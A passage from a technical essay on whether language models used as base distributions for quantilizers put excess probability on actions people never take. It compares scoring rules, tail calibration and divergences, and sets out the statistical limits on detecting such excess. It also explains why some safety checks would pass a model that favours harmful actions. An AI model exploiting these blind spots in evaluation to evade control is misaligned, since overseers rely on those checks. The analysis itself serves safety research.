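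This pattern matters because it also holds among strings with the same true probability. The model underestimated rare sentences that came from the language and overestimated equally rare strings produced by random changes. It also overestimated strings of randomly chosen tokens, and this result held in a second artificial language, which was based on a pretrained GPT-2 medium and sampled without lowering the temperature. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that these models spread probability too evenly over the possible sequences, as Hewitt's smoothing account would predict.

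The experiment measured ratios, however, not the total excess mass, which also matters for a quantilizer. Suppose a perturbed string has a true log probability of −200 and the model gives it −180. The model overestimates it by a factor of 485 million, but its probability is still less than 10⁻⁷⁸. Even 15 million such strings would have a total probability of only about 10⁻⁷¹. There are vastly more possible strings, so their total could still be large, but we cannot tell from the experiment whether ε is 0.00001 or 0.1.

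Unlike human behaviour, the artificial language also gets its probabilities from a softmax, so no string is strictly impossible. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has less structure than a natural language. They suspect that this made the task easier, and that the close similarity between the trained models and the model that generated the language did too. They also trained models on languages sampled at four temperatures and found that underestimation was worst for the most predictable languages. If human behaviour is more constrained than the artificial language, the distortion could be larger in models of people.

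### More recent measurements

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the perturbation test with known probabilities on a current model. The closest recent experiments use probabilistic automata, small machines that generate strings by moving at random between states. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) trained models on strings from 225 such automata and subtracted the known entropy from the models' test loss, which gives the forward KL divergence. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) divides the same divergence among an automaton's states and transitions. Both average over strings that the automaton produces, so they measure how well a model covers the true distribution, not where it puts excess probability.

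Some newer work measures excess directly by using outputs that cannot occur in the training data. A language model's tokenizer always splits a given text into the same tokens. Many other token sequences would produce the same characters, but these noncanonical sequences never appear in training, so their true probability is exactly zero.

In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the earlier comparison of M with M′ to these sequences, deleting them and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. For six models, they estimated the resulting reduction in loss, −log(1 − ε), in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats), using 2,000 samples per model. We can convert these reductions into excess mass.

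| Model | Reduction in loss, bits per string | Implied excess mass ε |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 73% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9–2.0 | 73–75% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8–0.9 | 43–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 62% |

These models put around half or more of their probability on whole strings that could never occur in their training data. Removing this excess lowered their held-out loss by only about 1 per cent or less, because the average loss was between 160 and 370 bits per string. Ordinary errors added far more to the loss. When Vieira and colleagues trained GPT-2 small further on newspaper text, its loss on similar text fell from about 201 to 144 bits, a drop some 30 times as large as the one from removing the excess.

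The percentages are so high partly because a single unusual split anywhere makes the whole string noncanonical, and the strings can be hundreds of tokens long. The excess at each step is small, and it is harmless in most uses because a reader sees the same characters however the model divided them. Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) notes that a 2023 study found the probability of invalid token sequences negligible, while later studies found the opposite. Still, the result is good evidence that a model trained on data that always follows a rule can learn the rule incompletely, with almost no increase in log loss.

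The amount of excess probability can differ greatly even between similar models. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) trained models to write out the grammatical structure of spoken sentences, a task in which some tokens are illegal at each step. Two models that predicted full structures put an average of 15.7 and 11.7 per cent of their probability on illegal tokens. Most of the others put between 0.07 and 1.3 per cent on them, and models that were given the brackets put at most 0.001 per cent. An average of 15.7 per cent per step adds at least 0.17 nats to the log loss, which a developer might notice, but an average of 0.001 per cent adds too little to notice.

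### When training pushes rare words down

There is also evidence of underestimation. Most developers train language models with Adam or a similar adaptive optimizer, which divides each change to the network by a running average of the size of recent changes. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that this division can lead a model to assign rare tokens lower probabilities than their frequencies in the data.

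When a rare token appears, training pushes its probability up sharply, but this also enlarges the running average, so the optimizer divides the push by a large number. Until the token appears again, training pushes its probability down a little at each step. The running average shrinks meanwhile, so the optimizer divides these small pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

Let κ be the average number of steps between appearances of the token, divided by the number of steps over which the running average effectively extends. For a simplified optimizer and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar proves that the model's probability settles at about

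κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

times the true frequency. This is 77 per cent for κ = 1, 22 per cent for κ = 5 and 3 per cent for κ = 10. In simulations where tokens appeared at random, the underestimation was even larger for κ above 1. Plain gradient descent, which does not divide by a running average, had no such bias.

With a common setting for the running average and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 10 for tokens rarer than about one in 800,000. Larger batches weaken the effect. With four million tokens per batch, κ reaches even 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 80 million.

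For a quantilizer, this bias is in the safe direction, and it could reduce the excess probability on very rare tokens. But it concerns a token's average probability over all contexts, and most things that no person would do or say involve ordinary words in the wrong place. The digits of a customer's card number are common tokens, so the bias would not make a model of the shop clerk any less likely to post them. LeBrun and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models with Adam, and the one they tested on perturbed sequences still overestimated the probability of those sequences.

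## Would another proper scoring rule detect the excess?

Log loss rises by only about ε nats when a model puts probability ε on actions people never take. It is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules, and some of the others penalize the same excess far more. But they also penalize the model far more for unusual actions that people do take, which makes their averages noisy. Under any rule, we still need enough human data to show that an action is missing.

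### Regret from a convex function

Let a forecaster's score be minus her loss, and let G(P) be the average score of a forecaster who reports the true distribution P. For log loss, G(P) is the sum of P(a) ln P(a), which is minus the entropy. Gneiting and Raftery prove a rigorous version of McCarthy and Savage's theorem that, apart from technical conditions, a rule is proper exactly when G is convex (its graph curves upwards like a bowl) and the scores come from the graph's tangents.

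Neyman gives a picture for an event that either happens or doesn't. Plot G against the probability of the event and draw the tangent at the forecast, say 0.4. The forecaster's score is the height of the tangent at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, her expected score is the height of the tangent at 0.7. The curve is higher there, and its height is what she would have earned on average by forecasting 0.7, so the gap between them is her regret. For any number of actions,

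regret = G(P) − G(M) − G′(M)·(P − M).

For each action a, the last term multiplies the slope of G at M by P(a) − M(a), then sums the products. Suppose G is half the sum of the squared probabilities. For the shop clerk and the first flawed model, which gives refunds too little probability and refusals too much, G(P) is 0.27, G(M) is 0.22 and the last term is 0.04, so the regret is 0.01. With this G, the regret is always half the sum of the squared differences between P and M, which is half the regret under the Brier score. Some distances between distributions don't correspond to a proper rule in this way, and Gneiting and Raftery give the Hellinger distance as an example.

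For a single event, regret also measures the loss from decisions based on the model's probability. Suppose the shop can buy a safeguard against posted card numbers that costs a fraction t of the damage it would prevent. The shop should buy it only if the probability of a posting is above t. If the true probability is p and the model gives a higher probability m, the shop buys needlessly whenever t is between p and m, and wastes t − p each time. Gneiting and Raftery explain that choosing a proper rule amounts to choosing a weight for each value of t. The Brier score weights them equally, while log loss gives t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is large near zero. An excess of ε misleads only buyers whose t is below ε, so a rule can detect it only by weighting those values heavily.

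### The price of excess under different rules

A convenient family of rules uses the weight t^(α−2), where a smaller α puts more weight near zero. The corresponding function is

G(P) = Σ P(a)^α / (α(α − 1)),

with suitable limits at α = 1, which gives log loss, and α = 0. Setting α = 2 gives the scaled Brier score above. If people never take an action and M gives it probability ε, its term in the regret is the integral of t × t^(α−2) from 0 to ε, which equals ε^α/α. If M spreads the same excess evenly over K such actions, the total becomes K^(1−α) × ε^α/α.

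| α | Regret for ε on one action | ε = 0.001 on one action | ε = 0.001 over 1,000 actions | Excess on one action that costs as much as the flawed clerk model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (scaled Brier) | ε²/2 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000000005 | 11% |
| 1 (log loss) | ε | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.8% |
| 1/2 | 2√ε | 0.063 | 2.0 | 0.19% |
| towards 0 | towards infinity | towards infinity | towards infinity | towards 0% |

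The rules use different units, so the last column gives the fairest comparison. Compared with log loss, the Brier score is about a third as sensitive to excess, and the rule with α = 1/2 is about twenty times as sensitive.

The middle columns count only the terms for the excess actions. The excess also lowers the probabilities of the clerk's real actions, which adds a regret of order ε². For the clerk, this addition matters only when α = 2, where it raises the first figure to 0.00000077 and the second to 0.00000027. For log loss, the convex-function formula adds M(a) − P(a) to every action's term in the KL divergence, which moves regret from people's real actions to the excess actions without changing the total.

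Spreading the excess more thinly lowers the penalty when α is above 1 and raises it when α is below 1. Under the rule with α = 1/2, a language model that spreads 0.001 of excess probability over 50,000 words at one step receives a penalty of 2√50, or about 14, but only 0.063 if all of it goes to one word. This rule is therefore good at detecting the thin smoothing that truncation sampling removes, but less good at detecting a single bad action with a high proxy utility, which is the greater danger for a quantilizer.

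### A rule with α = 1/2

When a person takes action a, the loss under this rule is

2/√M(a) + 2 Σ √M(b),

where the sum runs over all possible actions b. The first term depends on what the person did, and the developer can compute the second from the model alone. If M puts 0.001 on posting card numbers and is otherwise a perfect model of the clerk, its expected loss is 6.464, against 6.400 for a perfect model. The second term accounts for 0.0616 of the 0.0632 increase.

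Log loss has no such second term because it is local, which means it depends only on the probability of the action that occurred. It is the only local proper rule when there are more than two possible outcomes, as *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) specifies. With only two, every proper rule is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes a wider class, in which the score has one term for the observed outcome and another for the whole forecast. This class includes every rule in the family above.

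*Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) lists non-local rules for language models: the Brier score, its generalization to other powers, and the spherical score, which divides the probability of the outcome by the length of the forecast vector. Non-locality alone does not help, because the spherical score's regret is also proportional to ε² for small ε. The non-local part of both the Brier and spherical scores penalizes forecasts that concentrate their probability, whereas with α = 1/2 it penalizes forecasts that spread it out.

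In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) argues for locality. Du warns that non-local rules can give "unfortunate" evaluations, notes that they lack log loss's direct interpretation in bits, and recommends always including log loss. A non-local rule can give a better score to the forecast that assigned less probability to what happened. Suppose the clerk gives a refund. One model assigned 0.7 to refunds and spread the other 0.3 over 1,000 odd actions, while a second assigned 0.6 to refunds and 0.4 to replacements. With α = 1/2, the first model's loss is 38.7 and the second's is 5.4. This is a merit for a developer who needs a base distribution without odd actions, though someone paying a forecaster to predict refunds might find it unfair.

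More seriously, the second term rises by the same amount whether or not people take the action. If the clerk actually posted a card number once in 1,000 complaints, a correct model would have the same 2√0.001 in its second term. Only the first term, which depends on the demonstrations, can differ between the two cases.

That term is very noisy. When the clerk takes an action to which a perfect model gives probability 0.00001, the loss jumps by 632. The average of the squared first term is Σ P(a) × 4/P(a), which is 4 times the number of actions people take, so each action adds 4, however rare it is. Log loss has no comparable problem because a logarithm grows slowly.

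Suppose our clerk also has some unusual responses, with a total probability of 0.001. Under every proper rule, part of the loss is unavoidable. The table shows how many complaints the developer would need, if they somehow knew that part, for an excess of 0.001 on one action to raise the average loss by two standard errors.

| The clerk's unusual responses | Complaints needed with log loss | Complaints needed with α = 1/2 |
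|---|---|---|
| 100, each once in 100,000 complaints | 2.4 million | 400,000 |
| 10,000, each once in 10 million complaints | 2.9 million | 40 million |

The rule with α = 1/2 is better for the first clerk and much worse for the second. People writing whole answers vary far more than either clerk. The second term is also impractical to calculate for whole answers, because it sums over every answer the model could give.

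### If the true probabilities were known

Lowering α increases the penalty for overestimates, but it increases the penalty for underestimates faster. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same family, with an exponent equal to 2 − α in the notation used here. They prove that overestimating and underestimating a probability by the same factor incur equal penalties at α = 1/2. The penalty is larger for the overestimate when α is above 1/2 and for the underestimate when α is below 1/2. The following figures are for an action with a true probability of one in a billion.

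| α | Overestimated 10,000-fold | Underestimated 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1/2 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 9,990 |

A quantilizer can tolerate underestimates, so a developer has a reason not to set α below 1/2. But for any α above zero, the penalty for a large overestimate is close to M(a)^α/α, so these rules, like log loss, are insensitive to the ratio M(a)/P(a).

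Parulekar and Liu solve this for a case where the true probabilities are available. They were comparing methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random input, ranks a particular token first. An earlier project had run the models on 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. Parulekar and Liu took 256 tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and divided each regret by the true probability raised to the power α. A tenfold error then adds about the same loss at either end of that range. An optional "rarity premium" gives the rarest events still more weight. The score remains proper because the weight depends on the true probability, not the estimate. A small constant keeps the loss finite when a method estimates zero.

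Which method scored better depended on the choice of α. QLD, an existing method, tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, is less biased but sometimes gives estimates far too low.

| Language model | GA-AMLS, α = 1/2 | QLD, α = 1/2 | GA-AMLS, α = 0 | QLD, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

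For an audit of catastrophic risks, they recommend settings that correspond to α of −1 or lower, which penalize underestimates most heavily. This suits their problem, where an underestimate means missing a way the model can fail. When a developer checks a base distribution, the model's probabilities are forecasts of human behaviour, and the dangerous error is instead to overestimate them.

Log loss itself detects the excess well if each action's regret is weighted by the inverse of its true probability. For an overestimate by a factor of k, the weighted regret is k − 1 − ln k, or about 9,990 when k is 10,000. The main obstacle is therefore obtaining the weights, not choosing the convex function. Nobody has the true probabilities of human actions, and the weight for an action people never take would be infinite. LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language would be a suitable place to try the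 method, because they could compute its probabilities exactly.

Even 4.3 billion samples leave the rarest reference values uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in that many samples, so its estimated frequency has a relative standard error of 48 per cent. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1/2 without the rarity premium.

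### A limit on every proper rule

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove results that largely rule out finding a rule outside this family that would detect the excess. The results concern max-functionals, which are properties of a distribution whose value for a mixture of two distributions is always the larger of the two separate values. One example is the highest value a quantity can take. Another is whether a distribution gives a forbidden set S positive probability, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A mixture gives S positive probability if either of its components does, so its value is the larger of theirs.

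No score can reliably reward the right answer to a question about whether something ever happens. Suppose the shop pays an expert to say whether its clerk ever posts card numbers, and bases the payment on what the clerk does next. To reward the right answer, "no" must earn more on average if the clerk is careful and never posts them, and "yes" must earn more if he is careless and sometimes does. Now suppose he behaves like that careless clerk on a fraction λ of days and like the careful one on the rest. The average advantage of "yes" is then λ times a positive number plus 1 − λ times a negative one, so "no" earns more when λ is small enough, even though the right answer is "yes" for every λ above zero.

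Some properties that no score can reward directly can be calculated from others that a score can reward. The variance, for instance, follows from the mean and the mean of the squares. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under certain regularity conditions, no finite number of such quantities determines a non-constant max-functional. The probability of S, by contrast, is the average of a variable that is 1 when the action is in S and 0 otherwise, so a score can reward an accurate estimate of it. This is also why a developer who can name S can estimate its probability by counting.

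Asking for the whole distribution doesn't avoid the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that a forecast can have a different max-functional from the truth, by as much as one likes, while its expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible. Their proof contains a useful inequality. For the mixture M = (1 − ε)P + εR, any proper rule satisfies

regret of M ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × D,

where D is the regret of someone who forecasts P when the actions actually come from R. To charge 0.1 for an excess of 0.00001, a rule must therefore charge at least about 10,000 when people turn out to behave like R and the forecaster had relied on P. The noise of the rule with α = 1/2 is one instance of this trade-off. A rule that is very sensitive to small excesses has to impose enormous penalties for surprises.

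The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite, which fails for log loss and for α = 1/2 when a forecast gives zero probability to something that happens. The regrets under both rules still shrink to zero with ε, as the formulas above show. The limit at α = 0 is an exception because it gives any excess an infinite penalty, but it is useless here. Its G(P) is minus the sum of ln P(a), which is infinite if people never take some action, so even a perfect forecast would not get a finite score.

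Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, think that such results are weaker evidence against scoring rules than they seem. The same argument applies to ordinary properties such as the variance, because mixing in a tiny amount of a sufficiently wide distribution can change the variance by any amount. They also point out that with n observations, if nε is small, no method can distinguish the mixture from the true distribution. A quantilizer needs its excess to be well below q, not exactly zero, and the difficulty is that the number of demonstrations limits how small an excess any method can detect.

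### Scores for a single number

Every action has a proxy utility, so a developer can also compare the distribution of proxy utility under the model with the human one. A common scoring rule for numerical forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the question "will the number be below x?" and integrates the result over all x. Its regret is the area under the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions. For the mixture (1 − ε)P + εR, this is ε² times the regret of forecasting R alone, so a small excess barely changes the expected score unless R's proxy utilities are extremely far from P's.

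CRPS does have one advantage over log loss. It always gives a worse score to a forecast that is too wide by some factor than to one that is too narrow by the same factor (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025, *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*). The quadratic score, which is the Brier score for continuous quantities, always does the opposite, and the spherical score rates the two equally. Log loss gives the wide forecast the better score for most of the common distributions examined in the paper, including the normal, exponential and Laplace, but not for all of them.

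When outcomes follow a normal distribution, forecasting twice the true standard deviation adds 0.32 nats to the expected log loss, while forecasting half of it adds 0.81. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) reverses the order, with the wider forecast adding 0.092 true standard deviations to the expected score and the narrower one adding 0.046. The wider forecast, which has the lower log loss, gives outcomes more than four true standard deviations from the mean about 700 times their real probability.

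The difference also appears in real forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked the leading entries in a public collection of Covid-19 forecasts by both rules. They found that entries with wide forecasts generally did at least as well under log loss as under CRPS, while narrow ones did better under CRPS. One entry ranked sixth by log loss and second by CRPS. A developer who chose base distributions by CRPS would tend to pick ones with thinner tails, which is safer, but could still miss a small separate lump of excess probability.

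### Weighted scores

Multiplying the loss by a larger weight when the outcome is extreme puts more emphasis on the tail, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that the resulting score is not proper unless the weight is constant. If the shop multiplied the log loss by ten whenever the clerk refused a complaint, the best-scoring forecast would give refusals a probability of 53 per cent, although he refuses only 10 per cent of complaints.

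Proper versions apply the weight differently. Weighted CRPS counts only the thresholds x that matter, such as those above some high value u. The censored likelihood score treats all outcomes outside the region of interest as one outcome and then applies log loss. If the region is a set S of actions that people never take, and M gives S probability ε, every demonstration has the same loss, −ln(1 − ε), so the rule becomes the earlier test of a named set.

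Weighting therefore removes irrelevant variation but adds no observations in the tail, so the developer still needs about 3/ε demonstrations. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that Brehmer and Strokorb's limit still applies to weighted rules, and prove that using a whole class of rules together doesn't avoid it.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly. For a high threshold t, their occurrence ratio divides the frequency with which real outcomes exceed t by the average forecast probability of exceeding it. They also check severity, which is whether the outcomes that exceed t are as far above it as the forecasts implied. A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity matches as t approaches the highest value that real outcomes can reach. They developed the method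 for extreme weather and applied it to rainfall forecasts in Europe.

If the outcome is proxy utility, the occurrence ratio is P(S)/M(S), where S is the set of actions that score above t. This is the inverse of the ratio that a quantilizer needs to limit. The developer doesn't have to list the dangerous actions, because the proxy utility determines S. For example, suppose we have 10,000 human decisions to compare with the model of stock traders, which gives probability 0.001 to breaking into the exchange, an action that earns more than any trade.

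| Share of human decisions above the threshold | Occurrence ratio | Human decisions expected above it | Number M predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

At the lowest threshold, chance could easily explain the difference. At the middle threshold, if M were right, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing as few as 10 human decisions. At the highest threshold, the record will probably contain no human decisions, which is strong evidence that M predicts too many. But as with any named set, a record without cases cannot show how large the overestimate is or that a model is safe.

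The severity check matters because the model's forecast changes with the situation. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts the right number of extreme outcomes overall but expects them on the wrong occasions, so the occurrence ratio is perfect and only the severity check reveals the error. They prove that the occurrence ratio is enough for a single fixed forecast.

Both checks measure only the proxy utility. If the model replaced the traders' most profitable legal trades with break-ins that earned the same amounts equally often, its distribution of profits would match the traders' exactly, and it would pass at every threshold.

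## Which divergences respond to overestimates, and can they be estimated?

A developer can estimate the average of a proper scoring rule from human actions without knowing how likely each action was. Other measures of the difference between P and M respond much more strongly when M overestimates a rare action. But they depend on P's value for actions that seldom or never appear in the human record, so a developer can rarely compute them.

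### Two numbers for each divergence

An f-divergence compares two distributions by applying a convex function f to the ratio of their probabilities:

D(P||M) = Σ M(a) × f(P(a)/M(a)).

Forward KL, reverse KL and total variation all have this form, with different functions f. The function must be zero at a ratio of 1, so that the divergence is zero when M equals P. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023) also requires f to be flat at that point, which settles how much each action contributes to the divergence. Otherwise, adding a multiple of t − 1 to f would change these contributions without changing their total, because P and M both sum to 1.

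If people never take an action, the ratio is 0 and the action adds a penalty of M(a) × f(0) to the divergence. If M gives zero probability to an action people do take, the penalty is P(a) times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows.

| Divergence | f(t), where t = P/M | f(0): model only | Limit of f(t)/t: people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t ln t − t + 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | t − 1 − ln t | infinite | 1 |
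| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√t − 1)² | 1 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ t ln(2t/(1 + t)) + ½ ln(2/(1 + t)) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Chi-squared, divided by M | (t − 1)² | 1 | infinite |
| Chi-squared, divided by P | (t − 1)²/t | infinite | 1 |

The two chi-squared forms sum the squared differences (P − M)², dividing each one by M in one form and by P in the other. Jensen–Shannon averages the KL divergences from P and from M to their midpoint.

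Suppose M has an excess of ε outside the support of P and is otherwise accurate. The smooth divergences in the table are then about f(0) × ε, and total variation is exactly ε because it also counts the probability missing elsewhere. So an f-divergence penalizes this excess either roughly in proportion to ε or infinitely. The finite divergences differ little. The ordinary errors of the first flawed model of the shop clerk add as much log loss as an excess of 3.8 per cent. Under squared Hellinger distance, that model does as badly as an excess of 2.1 per cent.

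Reverse KL can't rank language models if there is any text that people never write. A language model's softmax gives every word some probability, so every such model gives that text some probability and has infinite reverse KL, whether the total is a tenth or a billionth.

### One overestimate under each measure

The differences are clearer for an action that people do take, but very rarely. Suppose again that its true probability is 10⁻⁹, that M gives it 10⁻⁵, and that M gives all other actions the correct relative probabilities. The last column swaps the two probabilities.

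| Measure | 10⁻⁹ forecast as 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ forecast as 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.000010 | 0.000082 |
| Reverse KL | 0.000082 | 0.000010 |
| Total variation | 0.000010 | 0.000010 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0000098 | 0.0000098 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0000035 | 0.0000035 |
| Chi-squared, divided by M | 0.000010 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared, divided by P | 0.10 | 0.000010 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio M/P | 9.2 | 0.000010 |

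People often suggest reverse KL first for catching unrealistic output because it averages over the model's own samples. Here it is only about eight times as large as forward KL. It multiplies the model's probability by roughly ln(M/P) − 1, and the logarithm of a 10,000-fold error is only 9.2. This action would add one nat only if its true probability were about e^(−100,000). The chi-squared divergence with P in the denominator grows in proportion to M/P, so it would reach 1 if the true probability were 10⁻¹⁰.

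### The largest ratio

The last measure in the table is also called the Rényi divergence of M from P of infinite order. For an order α other than 1, the Rényi divergence is

ln(Σ M(a)^α × P(a)^(1−α)) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence becomes reverse KL as its order α approaches 1. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence with P in the denominator. Higher orders give more weight to the largest ratios. For the overestimate in the table, the divergence is 0.000082 at order 1, 0.095 at order 2 and 9.2 at infinite order.

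Rényi divergences also connect quantilizers with ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent chooses action probabilities to maximize expected proxy utility, minus a penalty proportional to their Rényi divergence from a base distribution. At order 1, this is a KL penalty, and the best choice multiplies each action's base probability by an exponential function of its proxy utility. At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's, so if the agent accepts a largest ratio of 1/q, its best choice is a quantilizer. Limits on finite-order divergences, including KL, are looser.

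Only a limit on the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the base's gives a simple limit relative to people, because the quantilizer's factor of 1/q and M's largest overestimate multiply. KL limits don't combine like this, as the coin example showed. The agent's designers can read the probabilities that the agent and its base assign, so they can estimate how far the agent is from its base by sampling from the agent. They can't estimate the distance between the base and people this way because they can't read P.

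A limit on the largest ratio is too strict a requirement on M. If M gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to something people never do, the ratio is infinite, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do it with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁷ per decision.

### The hockey-stick divergence

A better measure would tolerate moderate overestimates, and would count a large one only in proportion to the probability involved. The hockey-stick divergence does this. It takes its name from the shape of its f, and *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* traces it to a 2010 work on channel coding. For a factor λ of at least 1, it is

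H = Σ max(M(a) − λP(a), 0).

Only actions that M overestimates by more than a factor of λ contribute, and each contributes M(a) − λP(a). In terms of the first table, f(0) is 1 and the limit for the opposite error is 0.

The divergence leads directly to a limit on cost. Every action satisfies

M(a) ≤ λP(a) + max(M(a) − λP(a), 0),

because the last term makes up any difference. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, between 0 and C. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives

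expected cost under M ≤ λ × expected human cost + C × H.

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most this amount divided by q. The bound holds for every λ, so the operators can use the λ that gives the lowest bound.

The stock traders in the earlier example rig the market once in 100,000 decisions, at a cost of £1 million each time, which averages £10 per decision. Suppose M gives rigging three times its true probability and gives a probability of 0.001 to breaking into the exchange, which no trader does and which would also cost £1 million. M also overestimates the probabilities of various harmless trades by a total of 0.05, but none by more than a factor of two.

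| λ | Hockey-stick divergence | Bound on expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05102 | £51,030 |
| 2 | 0.00101 | £1,030 |
| 3 | 0.00100 | £1,030 |
| 10 | 0.00100 | £1,100 |

At λ = 1 the divergence equals total variation, and harmless errors account for nearly all of the bound. At λ = 2 those errors contribute nothing, and the bound equals M's actual expected cost of £1,030. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's bound is £103,000.

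This divergence suits a quantilizer better than the other measures here because it ignores errors that cannot make the quantilizer dangerous. But it doesn't measure whether M is a good imitation. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) points out that the divergence can be zero even when the two distributions differ. A model could do well on this measure and still underestimate useful actions so badly that the quantilizer never finds them.

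The divergence also equals the largest value of M(S) − λP(S) over all sets of actions S, so any particular set gives a lower bound on it. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for checking privacy guarantees, trains a classifier to pick the set. The auditor has found a violation if that set gives a value clearly above zero, but a lower value doesn't rule one out, because another set might reveal it.

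### What finite samples can evaluate

Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, ask which measures a developer can use to compare models when the true distribution is known only from samples. The evaluator knows the exact probabilities that two models assign and receives held-out samples from the true distribution. A measure is strongly evaluable if the evaluator can, with high probability, choose the better model up to a small tolerance, using a number of samples that may depend on the tolerance but not on the models or the true distribution. It is weakly evaluable if this is possible only when the chosen model is allowed to be worse by a constant factor.

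| Measure | Can finite samples rank two models? |
|---|---|
| Difference on one test with bounded results | Yes |
| Largest difference over a limited class of yes-or-no tests | Yes |
| Total variation, the largest difference over all such tests | Within a factor of 3, and no better |
| Difference on one test with unbounded results | Not in general |
| Forward KL, and Rényi divergences of P from M of order above 1 | No |
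| Coverage profile | No, except under extra conditions |

A class of tests is limited in this sense if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection of actions that the tests can divide in every possible way. For a single yes-or-no test, the standard inequality behind the result requires about 1.8 million demonstrations to estimate a frequency to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. Testing a named set took only 3,000 demonstrations, because the developer just had to notice that the expected cases were missing.

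The positive result for total variation is of little use for detecting excess mass. If one model has a distance of 0.02 and another 0.05, the evaluator may choose either. Ordinary errors also usually account for most of the distance, and total variation weights underestimates and overestimates equally.

The proof for KL and Rényi divergences uses two models that differ only on two rare actions. Suppose model A gives the actions probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, model B swaps them, and one of the two models is the true distribution. There is a 99 per cent chance that neither action appears in 1,000 demonstrations. The evaluator then has to guess, and a wrong guess selects a model that overestimates one action 10,000-fold. More data would distinguish A from B, but the actions could always be rarer, so no fixed number of samples is always enough.

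Aiyer and colleagues state the theorem for divergences of the truth from the model, which penalize underestimates. Because the two models are mirror images, the same argument applies to reverse KL and the largest ratio M/P. But in this example, a wrong guess gives an error of 9.2 in the logarithm of the largest ratio, 0.1 in chi-squared with P in the denominator, and only 0.00009 nats in KL in either direction. For the error in KL to reach one nat with actions this rare, the theorem requires a probability of around e^(−100,000).

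They also examine using held-out log loss to rank models by their total variation distance from the true distribution P. The model with the lower loss can be farther from P than the other by any factor, partly because points that are impossible under P never appear in the test data. The ranking becomes reliable if one candidate's probabilities are all within a small percentage of the true ones. But such a candidate assigns no probability outside the support of P, so a developer looking for excess probability would have to assume that one model has none there.

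Testing for differential privacy is a closely related problem. A program that answers questions about a database is differentially private if changing one person's record has little effect on the distribution of its outputs. The strict version limits the largest ratio between the output distributions before and after the change, while the approximate version limits their hockey-stick divergence. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that no number of samples is enough to verify the strict version if the tester sees only outputs. For the approximate version, a number of samples proportional to n/τ² is enough, where n is the number of possible outputs and τ is the tolerance.

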